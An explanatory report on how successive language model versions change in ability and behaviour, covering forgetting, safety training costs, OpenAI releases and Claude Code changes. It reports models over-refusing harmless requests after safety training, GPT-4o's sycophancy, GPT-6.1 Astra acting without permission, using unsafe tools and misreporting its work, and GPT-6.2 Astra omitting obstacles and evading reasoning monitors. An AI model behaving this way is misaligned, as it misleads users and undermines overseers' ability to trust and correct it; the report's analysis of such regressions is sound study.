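Researchers had expected this kind of training to cause a real loss. They use the term "alignment tax" for a fall in general ability that comes with making a model more helpful, honest or safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of several models, but some loss remained.

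GPT-4 seems to have lost little ability in its original post-training. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report compared the base model with the finished model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not changed the model's ability much.

Post-training did change GPT-4's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups by probability and compare each group's average probability with its accuracy:

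calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − probability_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total number of answers. On part of MMLU, OpenAI measured an error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the finished one. The average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points, while exam scores stayed level.

After post-training, GPT-4's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct, which is a different kind of damage from forgetting. A program that sends the model's uncertain answers to a human reviewer would work less well, although the exam average doesn't show a problem. The same change can also move a benchmark score if the benchmark gives credit for declining to answer when unsure.

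### When training on one task harms others

Machine-learning researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, which they call catastrophic forgetting. How much a language model forgets depends largely on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with dozens of settings. They then tested it on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. Scores on these benchmarks hardly moved when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

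Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each answer y:

KL = Σ p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

The main experiment used a tiny image network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. If the image showed an even digit, they accepted any even digit as a correct answer.

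Suppose the old network, given a handwritten 4, answers "4" with 80% probability and "9" with 20%. Network A learns to answer "4" 99% of the time and "9" 1%. Network B learns to answer "0" for every even digit, and gives "0" 98% of the time, "4" 1% and "9" 1%. Both answer with an even digit 99% of the time, so they get the same score, but the KL divergence from the old network is 0.43 for A and 4.1 for B.

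Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions like A because it strengthens answers the model already gives, and the old network almost never outputs "0". Supervised fine-tuning can just as well produce B if the examples contain it.

In the digit experiment, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. When the researchers designed training examples with the smallest possible KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation, 71%. The researchers do not know why a larger shift on the new task should damage old skills, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

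In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found KL divergence a poorer guide to how much a model forgets. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion weights on instruction-following, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to imitate a larger model's answers to MMLU questions, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the other tests.

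In the two smallest models tested, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Llama 3.2 1B shifted about 20 times further when it learned Countdown from its own correct answers than when it learned MMLU the same way, yet it lost 25 points on other tasks after Countdown and 35 after MMLU. Some of the disagreement may come from method, because this correlation pools three different tasks and uses KL estimates from only 100 examples. Sheng and Lu (2026) call the question unsettled in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They found that such measures were useful mainly for harder mathematics and code in real updates of open models.

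Both groups do agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because the model trains on answers it has just written. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had a model write fresh answers before each pass through the training data, supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting. Answers written once, before training began, were not enough to keep forgetting this low.

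Their figures for forgetting need some caution, though, because they include changes in behaviour. Two of the other tests measure how the model handles harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, which compares chat replies with GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training and 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win occasionally, so a rate of zero suggests that it was treating ordinary messages as arithmetic puzzles.

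Commercial post-training also covers many tasks, whereas these experiments used one, so a provider's models may well lose less ability. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that models got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, and the reverse. Post-training a base model brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting. Model merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. The gains also qualify Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument, which assumed that models acquire their abilities in pre-training and that later training only brings them out or suppresses them.

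### What safety training costs a reasoning model

The largest reported losses come from safety training applied to models that reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct. They trained it on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, using either DirectRefusal, a dataset with a short fixed thought before each refusal, or SafeChain, which has long reasoning instead. AIME24 is a set of competition math problems, and the last column gives the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

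| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at mathematics and science than the chat model was before any reasoning training. The short, fixed thoughts in the training examples may have taught it to stop thinking early on every kind of question, much as GPT-4 stopped writing out its steps in June 2023. Training on SafeChain lowered mathematics and science scores far less, but it also removed far fewer harmful answers.

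Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain hardly affected one model, a relative of the DeepSeek model that had written SafeChain's reasoning. They suspected that examples in a model's own style do less harm. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having a smaller model, s1.1-7B, restate each safety example in its own words before training on it. Its average on four reasoning tests was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal data and 48.7% after training on the reworded data, so rewording avoided most of the loss. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original wording and 96.3% with the new wording. The remaining nine-point loss in reasoning is compatible with Chen and Razin's finding that a model's own answers help less if it wrote them all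 before training.

Lost knowledge can't explain all of the measured loss. After training on another safety dataset, R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose questions have up to ten options. Random guessing would score at least 10%, so the model probably often refused, ran out of tokens or ignored the required format. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. Even before safety training, the model scored only half as high on this test as an ordinary chat model of the same size.

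Some training methods avoid most of the cost. *SAVeR²* mixes safety examples with mathematics and code and computes two directions at each step: g_s, the change in the weights that would improve safety, and g_r, the change that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, which means that their dot product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of g_s:

g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

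For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the dot product is −1 and the corrected direction is (0, 2). The step still improves safety but no longer worsens reasoning. This holds exactly only for very small steps, and a larger step can still harm reasoning somewhat.

A DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights averaged 65.5% across five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge before safety training. It averaged 64.8% after training with *SAVeR²* and 61.5% after training with STAR-1, another safety dataset. Without the correction, the MATH-500 score after *SAVeR²* was 90.6% instead of 93.1%. That gap is only about 1.4 standard errors on 500 problems, so the correction may matter less than the mixed training data.

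However, the same 7-billion-weight model refused 5% of harmless requests before safety training and 48% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%. *SAVeR²* can therefore leave a model's mathematical ability intact and still lower its score on a benchmark about, say, poisons or computer security, because the model attempts fewer of the questions.

### How to test for a lost ability

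The easiest check is to read the failed answers and sort them into refusals, unfinished answers, answers in the wrong format and real mistakes. The tester can then grade the same answers again with more tolerant rules, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did when they removed the extra text around GPT-4's code. Regrading requires no new access to the model. The rules must not be too tolerant, though. A grader that accepts the right letter anywhere in the text also gives credit to a model that lists every option.

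New prompts can show whether a model still has an ability that it does not use by default. Testers usually send both versions the same prompt, which may favour the version it was written for. A better test of ability tries several prompts on each version, uses one set of questions to choose the best prompt for each, and compares their scores on another set. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the usual instruction to think step by step, so a tester would have needed another way to make it write out its working. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier research in which a carefully chosen prompt brought back abilities that a model seemed to have lost.

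If no prompt restores an ability, brief retraining may. The same paper cites two studies from 2024 in which a little retraining revived lost abilities or behaviours. Xie and colleagues point to related work on "spurious forgetting", in which a model seems to have lost knowledge that it still has. In their own experiments, Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten safety examples, and its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Ten examples are hardly enough to teach a model which requests are harmful, so it must have known most of that already.

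If fine-tuning on a few dozen examples restores a fallen mathematics score, the model had probably kept the ability, especially if the examples come from another subject and show only how to lay out an answer. Outsiders can run this test on open models, but on closed models only if the provider offers fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also teach the task afresh, so the tester should give the same examples to a similar model that was never good at the task. If that model improves just as quickly, the recovery is weak evidence that the updated model had kept the ability.

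## How does alignment training change the way successive versions treat users?

Alignment training affects a model's conversation more than its mathematics. It changes how much the model flatters people, when it refuses, and how it responds to someone in distress. Several OpenAI releases since April 2025 changed these behaviours, sometimes without a new model name. Often one behaviour improved while a related one got worse. OpenAI has explained the training in any detail for only one of these releases, a GPT-4o update that it began to withdraw after a single weekend.

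### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI had first tested the changes one at a time, and each looked like an improvement. One added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

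OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights of the signals, but invented numbers can show how changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and user feedback has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w)

flattering: 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w)

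If one change lowers w from 1 to 0.8, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change lowers w to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. This reversal happens once w falls below two thirds, and further training then makes the model more flattering.

Most of OpenAI's pre-launch tests were unlikely to detect sycophancy. A model can flatter users and still solve problems correctly, so the mathematics and coding scores did not reveal it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but this model did harm by agreeing with users who had no bad intent. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

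The trial with real users was even less likely to reveal the problem. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, so good ratings mainly confirmed that the training had worked and couldn't show whether a thumbs-up was the right thing to reward. A rating also covers only one answer at one moment, and someone may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant but regret it months later. In its first explanation, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

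Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover flattery and some testers worried more about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users, and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and user feedback. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test future updates for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

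The explanation is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company does not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery the signal caused. Memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

### GPT-5 Instant in August and October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress, but kept the same name. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company worked with mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. The table shows some results from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the new version with that of 15 August.

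| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Harassment and threats | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 0.49 | 0.52 |

In the first six rows, the score is the share of answers in which another language model found nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. Scores rose by 65 percentage points on the mental health test, which covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and by 47 points on the emotional reliance test, which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI also reports scores for 11 older categories of forbidden content, which rose by about five points on average. Only the extremism score fell.

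The two large gains come from new tests, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such tests understate the old version's performance. Suppose two versions each fail in 10% of conversations, and one version's failures are unrelated to the other's. If a tester collects the old version's failures and runs both versions on them, the old version will score 0% and the new one about 90%. In practice the old version would score above 0%, because its answers vary between attempts and some of the cases may come from other models' failures. The August version's 27% on mental health still doesn't show how well it handled ordinary conversations, and OpenAI warns against reading the error rates that way.

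The test conversations also put the old version at a disadvantage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), they are typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models. An older version may therefore have to continue from a mistake much like one it would make itself.

OpenAI also says that the update reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. Failures fell further on the new tests, by 90% on mental health (from 72.7% to 7.4%) and by 95% on emotional reliance (from 49.3% to 2.4%). The two sets of figures may cover different conversations, but one would expect a smaller reduction outside a test built from old failures. A reduction of 65% to 80% would still be a large improvement. A fairer comparison would draw conversations at random or collect the failures of both versions.

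Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell by two points. With about 4,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The hallucination rate rose by three points, or 2.7 standard errors, which is less likely to be due to chance, although OpenAI rounds these scores and the true changes could be up to a point larger or smaller. If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model got wrong, then right and wrong answers together made up 95% in August and 96% in October. In that case, the new version did not decline to answer more often than the old one, so its lower accuracy did not come from greater caution. OpenAI does not explain the drop.

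### Outside tests of ChatGPT with vulnerable users

There is independent evidence that GPT-5 treats vulnerable users better than GPT-4o did. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how the two models respond to a person who is becoming delusional. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, played an open-minded and very trusting user in 14 scenarios, five involving mania or psychosis and five involving conspiracy theories. ChatGPT replied 20 times in each conversation. The researchers ran every scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant, both through the API and on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

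Two research assistants marked each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, emotional escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing to a safer topic and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the total strength per reply, with the standard error in parentheses.

| Model and access | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
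|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

On the website, GPT-5 showed less than a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. The difference is 3.7 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even with only 14 conversations per model. The rise in helpful behaviour is less than one standard error. GPT-5 encouraged delusions much less, but the study doesn't show that it contradicted users more often.

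The models also differed in when they referred users to outside help. GPT-4o did so most often around its fourth reply and less often as the conversation went on. GPT-5 rarely referred users at first but did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was more likely to need help.

The results for single behaviours are less certain than the totals. The two assistants' ratings of sycophancy correlated at only 0.21, compared with 0.68 for referrals to help. GPT-5 still averaged a sycophancy score of 0.78 per reply, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. The score is weighted by strength, and even the mildest instance counts as 1, so there were at most 0.78 instances per reply and probably fewer.

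GPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it almost never referred the user to help there. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the gap was smaller. OpenAI says the two API names used in this study point to the models used in ChatGPT, but the website can add its own system prompt, filters and other software. OpenAI had also begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models, so a different model may have written some of the replies attributed to GPT-4o. A researcher who used only the API would have found that harmful behaviour fell with GPT-5 to less than a sixth of its GPT-4o level, twice the improvement that people on the website got.

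### A reversal under one alias

The same study contains the largest change under a single model name. Its scenarios come from SpiralBench, a benchmark by one of the co-authors, which had tested the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared those results with their own API tests from early October, using the same 14 prompts and GPT-5 as the grader. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

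The behaviour of `chatgpt-4o-latest` stayed roughly the same between those two times. If the simulated user or the grader had changed, GPT-4o's results should have shifted as well, so OpenAI most likely changed something about GPT-5.

The update of 3 October may well have caused the reversal, because it targeted behaviours very similar to those that changed. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the study, describes `gpt-5-chat-latest` as pointing to the snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses, so the alias should have received the update. But neither the study nor OpenAI's addendum gives the date when the alias moved, and the study dates its tests only to early October. If the researchers ran them on 1 or 2 October, the reversal must have had an earlier cause.

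Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarking is practically useless, because a company can deploy something quite different the day after a test. The GPT-4o alias hardly changed over the same two months, and the August result is still good evidence about the August model, though not about `gpt-5-chat-latest` in general.

### Small regressions in GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, less than six weeks after its October update to GPT-5. It described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. On tests of forbidden content, GPT-5.1 Instant scored higher than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category, but slightly lower than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at greater length, scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment,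 hateful language and sexual content.

For two of these behaviours, OpenAI also reported how often bad responses occurred in real conversations during an A/B test. The table compares each GPT-5.1 model with its direct predecessor.

| Model and behaviour | Prepared tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | slightly worse | slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | slightly worse | worse, low confidence |
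| Thinking, mental health | better | slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | slightly worse | better, high confidence |

In two of the four rows, the prepared tests and the real conversations give opposite results. Both results can be right because the prepared tests, unlike most real conversations, are close to a worst case. A version may handle ordinary emotional conversations better than its predecessor and still do worse after a hundred increasingly delusional messages.

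The real conversations also give very imprecise figures because bad responses are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a bad response, a trial with 10,000 conversations will include about ten, give or take three. A version that reduced the true rate by a fifth would produce about eight, which is too close to ten to distinguish the two versions.

OpenAI doesn't say what caused the regressions. A warmer style might encourage emotional attachment, but it would hardly explain a lower score on violent content. Part of the explanation may be that the October version had scored 0.976 on emotional reliance, so the next version's score had much more room to fall than to rise. The mental health and emotional reliance scores recovered a month later with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than GPT-5.1 on both measures and on self-harm, according to CCStartup's *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer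 for mental health* (2025). It also says that GPT-5.2 refused fewer requests for sexual text.

### Advice that nobody asked for

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can listen without trying to solve the problem, which none of the tests above measures. Their paper, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, compares 49 models in emotional-support conversations. In each scenario, a model talked with a simulated user for three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. A model scores well on one of these, "advice restraint", if it doesn't rush to give advice when the user wants to be heard.

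GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), while its average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. The researchers compared 26 pairs of successive versions from various companies, and the 2.44-point fall was the largest, followed by one of 0.47. GPT-5 also offered unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1.

Huang and colleagues then added an instruction to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and to give advice only if asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-5 could still hold back advice but didn't by default, much as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning.

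The size of the fall is uncertain. It ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points when other models simulated the user, and it may also depend on the judge. Two judges from other companies found less than half as much recovery after the instruction as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, because Sonnet had given GPT-5's default replies unusually low scores. If the fall depends on the judge to the same degree, it would be about 1.1 points, still the largest in the study. The judges' scores also correlated only modestly (about 0.40) with participants' own ratings of real support conversations, so some people may have welcomed advice that the judges marked down.

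Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness too strongly. They think the same pressure makes a model agreeable and leads it to solve problems when it should listen. The ChatGPT results don't fit this hypothesis well, since GPT-5 gave more advice than GPT-4.1 but flattered users less than GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may also differ in much more than alignment training. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, because switching it on and off in 11 models had no consistent effect.

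There is some indirect evidence that training matters more than size. Among 15 Qwen models, the quality of emotional support correlated more strongly with the model's generation (0.80) than with its number of weights (0.57). GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 of the points that GPT-5 had lost on advice restraint, but still scored slightly below GPT-4.1.

### Moral and political views

Successive versions also differ in the moral and political views they express, though the evidence is thinner. In *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, Naser (2026) followed moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, counts this study among several on changing behaviour that do not state how small a change they could reliably detect. Without that figure, readers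 can't easily tell a change in values from ordinary variation between answers.

Other studies disagree about which way models' political leanings shift. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults. Most models gave more weight than the average person to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise and less to those that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty. Larger and more capable models were further from the average. But *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) analysed 4,000 answers from successive GPT versions and found that the newer versions appeared less left-leaning. Both results can be true, because a model can give milder answers to political questions while its judgements on moral dilemmas move further from the public's.

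Post-training could explain such shifts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* suggests that loyalty conflicts with honesty in many dilemmas, such as when a friend asks for a lie, and that providers train directly for honesty. This training could lead a model to give less weight to loyalty, even if the provider didn't intend that. The study found that models from the same company resemble each other, which fits this explanation, but it used a small sample of questions and answers and did not test the cause.

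Behaviour also changes across generations of open models. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. The average difference between the scores of neighbouring generations was much larger than chance would produce, but it counts increases and decreases alike, so it doesn't show whether the newer models became more trustworthy.

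Some shifts in moral judgement may be unrelated to training. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how far models lean towards "yes" or "no" on moral questions, regardless of the content. In one model, one component of this bias halved within seven weeks, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. The model's recorded name had not changed, and its reasoning was switched off. The study could not identify the cause. A researcher who had tested two releases seven weeks apart could easily have attributed such a shift to new alignment training.

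### Side effects of narrow training

Outsiders can't rerun a provider's training to see what caused a change, but they can run controlled experiments on small open models. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then asked both models unrelated questions, such as whether they would take more resources or access than a task required.

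Training on correct medical advice did not make either model clearly more self-interested. When all the advice was harmful, the share of replies that declined the extra resources fell by 31 percentage points in Llama and by 12 in Qwen. It fell by 43 points in Qwen when Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning. The harmful examples didn't mention resources or access, so training on one subject had changed the models' behaviour on another.

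An overall score would have hidden how much worse Qwen became on self-interest. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, Qwen's average score with reasoning on fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score got worse by about 18 points.

Kaplan found that with 30 questions per behaviour, each in six wordings, his method could detect a change as small as about 3 points in a model that already behaved well nearly all the time, and 6 to 11 points in a less consistent one. Commercial post-training is much broader than these experiments and is not meant to teach harmful advice, so its side effects are probably smaller, and a test of this size could easily miss them.

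### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

By 2026, OpenAI's models were working on long tasks with little supervision, and treating users well had come to include staying within the user's permission and reporting honestly on the work. GPT-6 Astra did very well at staying within permission in OpenAI's tests, but its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had aimed to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model was better at complex tasks and stopped early less often. But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable in describing what it had done.

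A model that keeps going when it meets obstacles is also more likely to override limits the user wants it to respect. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the right balance is hard to find. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved a similar trade-off, since training for user approval had made the model less frank. OpenAI caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but noticed GPT-4o's flattery only after the update had reached users.

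OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and cost less than a third as much to run. The model's behaviour changed less. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Testing also showed that it was less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals.

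The reviewer thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, similar scores could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use, though the results quoted in the review don't show that this happened.

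Users will probably notice the change in style first. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra more concise and direct by default than earlier models, while GPT-6 Astra tended to give detailed answers with lists and tables. Two releases before that, GPT-5.6 had been more concise than GPT-5.5. Developers who told GPT-6 Astra to be brief may need to remove that instruction for GPT-6.2 Astra. When a user's intention is unclear, the new model may also propose a next step and wait for confirmation, which is roughly the opposite of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

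Such reversals are common in OpenAI's releases. Emotional reliance scores slipped with GPT-5.1 and rose with GPT-5.2. Advice restraint fell with GPT-5 and had largely recovered by GPT-5.4. Some of these reversals probably happen because a company adds tests for whatever went wrong last time, as OpenAI did for sycophancy after April 2025 and for mental health that autumn. A behaviour that nobody tests could get worse over several versions without any published score showing it.

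The causes of these changes are mostly unknown. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI named the training changes it suspected. For the October 2025 update, it described what it had trained the model to do, which explains the better responses to people in distress but not the lower SimpleQA accuracy. It gave no cause for GPT-5.1's regressions, and the explanation for GPT-5's unrequested advice is a hypothesis from outside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to mention obstacles may have a cause similar to that of the 2025 flattery. A report that mentions no obstacles looks more like finished work, so a grader could easily score it higher, but no published experiment has tested this. OpenAI has said it will investigate what made GPT-6.1 Astra worse.

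## Can a model behave differently when its weights have not changed?

Yes, because a provider can change the software and settings around a model overnight without retraining it. In March and April 2026, three such changes made Anthropic's coding tool worse while the weights stayed the same. Customers who used the same models through the API noticed no difference.

### The layers around a model

A benchmark run through the API bypasses most of what a company builds into its own apps, because the tester's software supplies the prompt, stores the conversation history and specifies the model. The benchmark still depends on the provider's servers.

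| Layer | What a change can do | Would an API benchmark show it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Alter tone, length or content | No, if only the app's prompt changed |
| Default reasoning effort | Make the model think and check more or less | Only if the tester uses the default and the API's default changed |
| Conversation history | Remove earlier messages or reasoning | No, if the tester's software keeps the history |
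| Routing between models | Let a different set of weights answer | Rarely, because the tester names the model |
| Numerical precision | Shift the probabilities of tokens slightly | Yes, if the effect is larger than the noise |
| Serving software | Pick wrong tokens or use a badly configured server | Yes, if enough requests are affected |

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming tool in which Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands over many turns. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

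| Change | In effect | Models | Affected sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour |
| Instruction to shorten replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All |

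Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, so it restored the old default. The company also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but it knowingly chose a default that did slightly worse in its tests, and most users only experience the model at its default setting.

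The bug came from an attempt to save money on old sessions. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, and discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user returns after an hour, the servers have to process the whole history again. Anthropic meant to shorten that history by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. For example, Claude might work out early on that it must not rename a function because another program calls it. A few turns later, that reason would be gone from its input, and Claude might well rename the function. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

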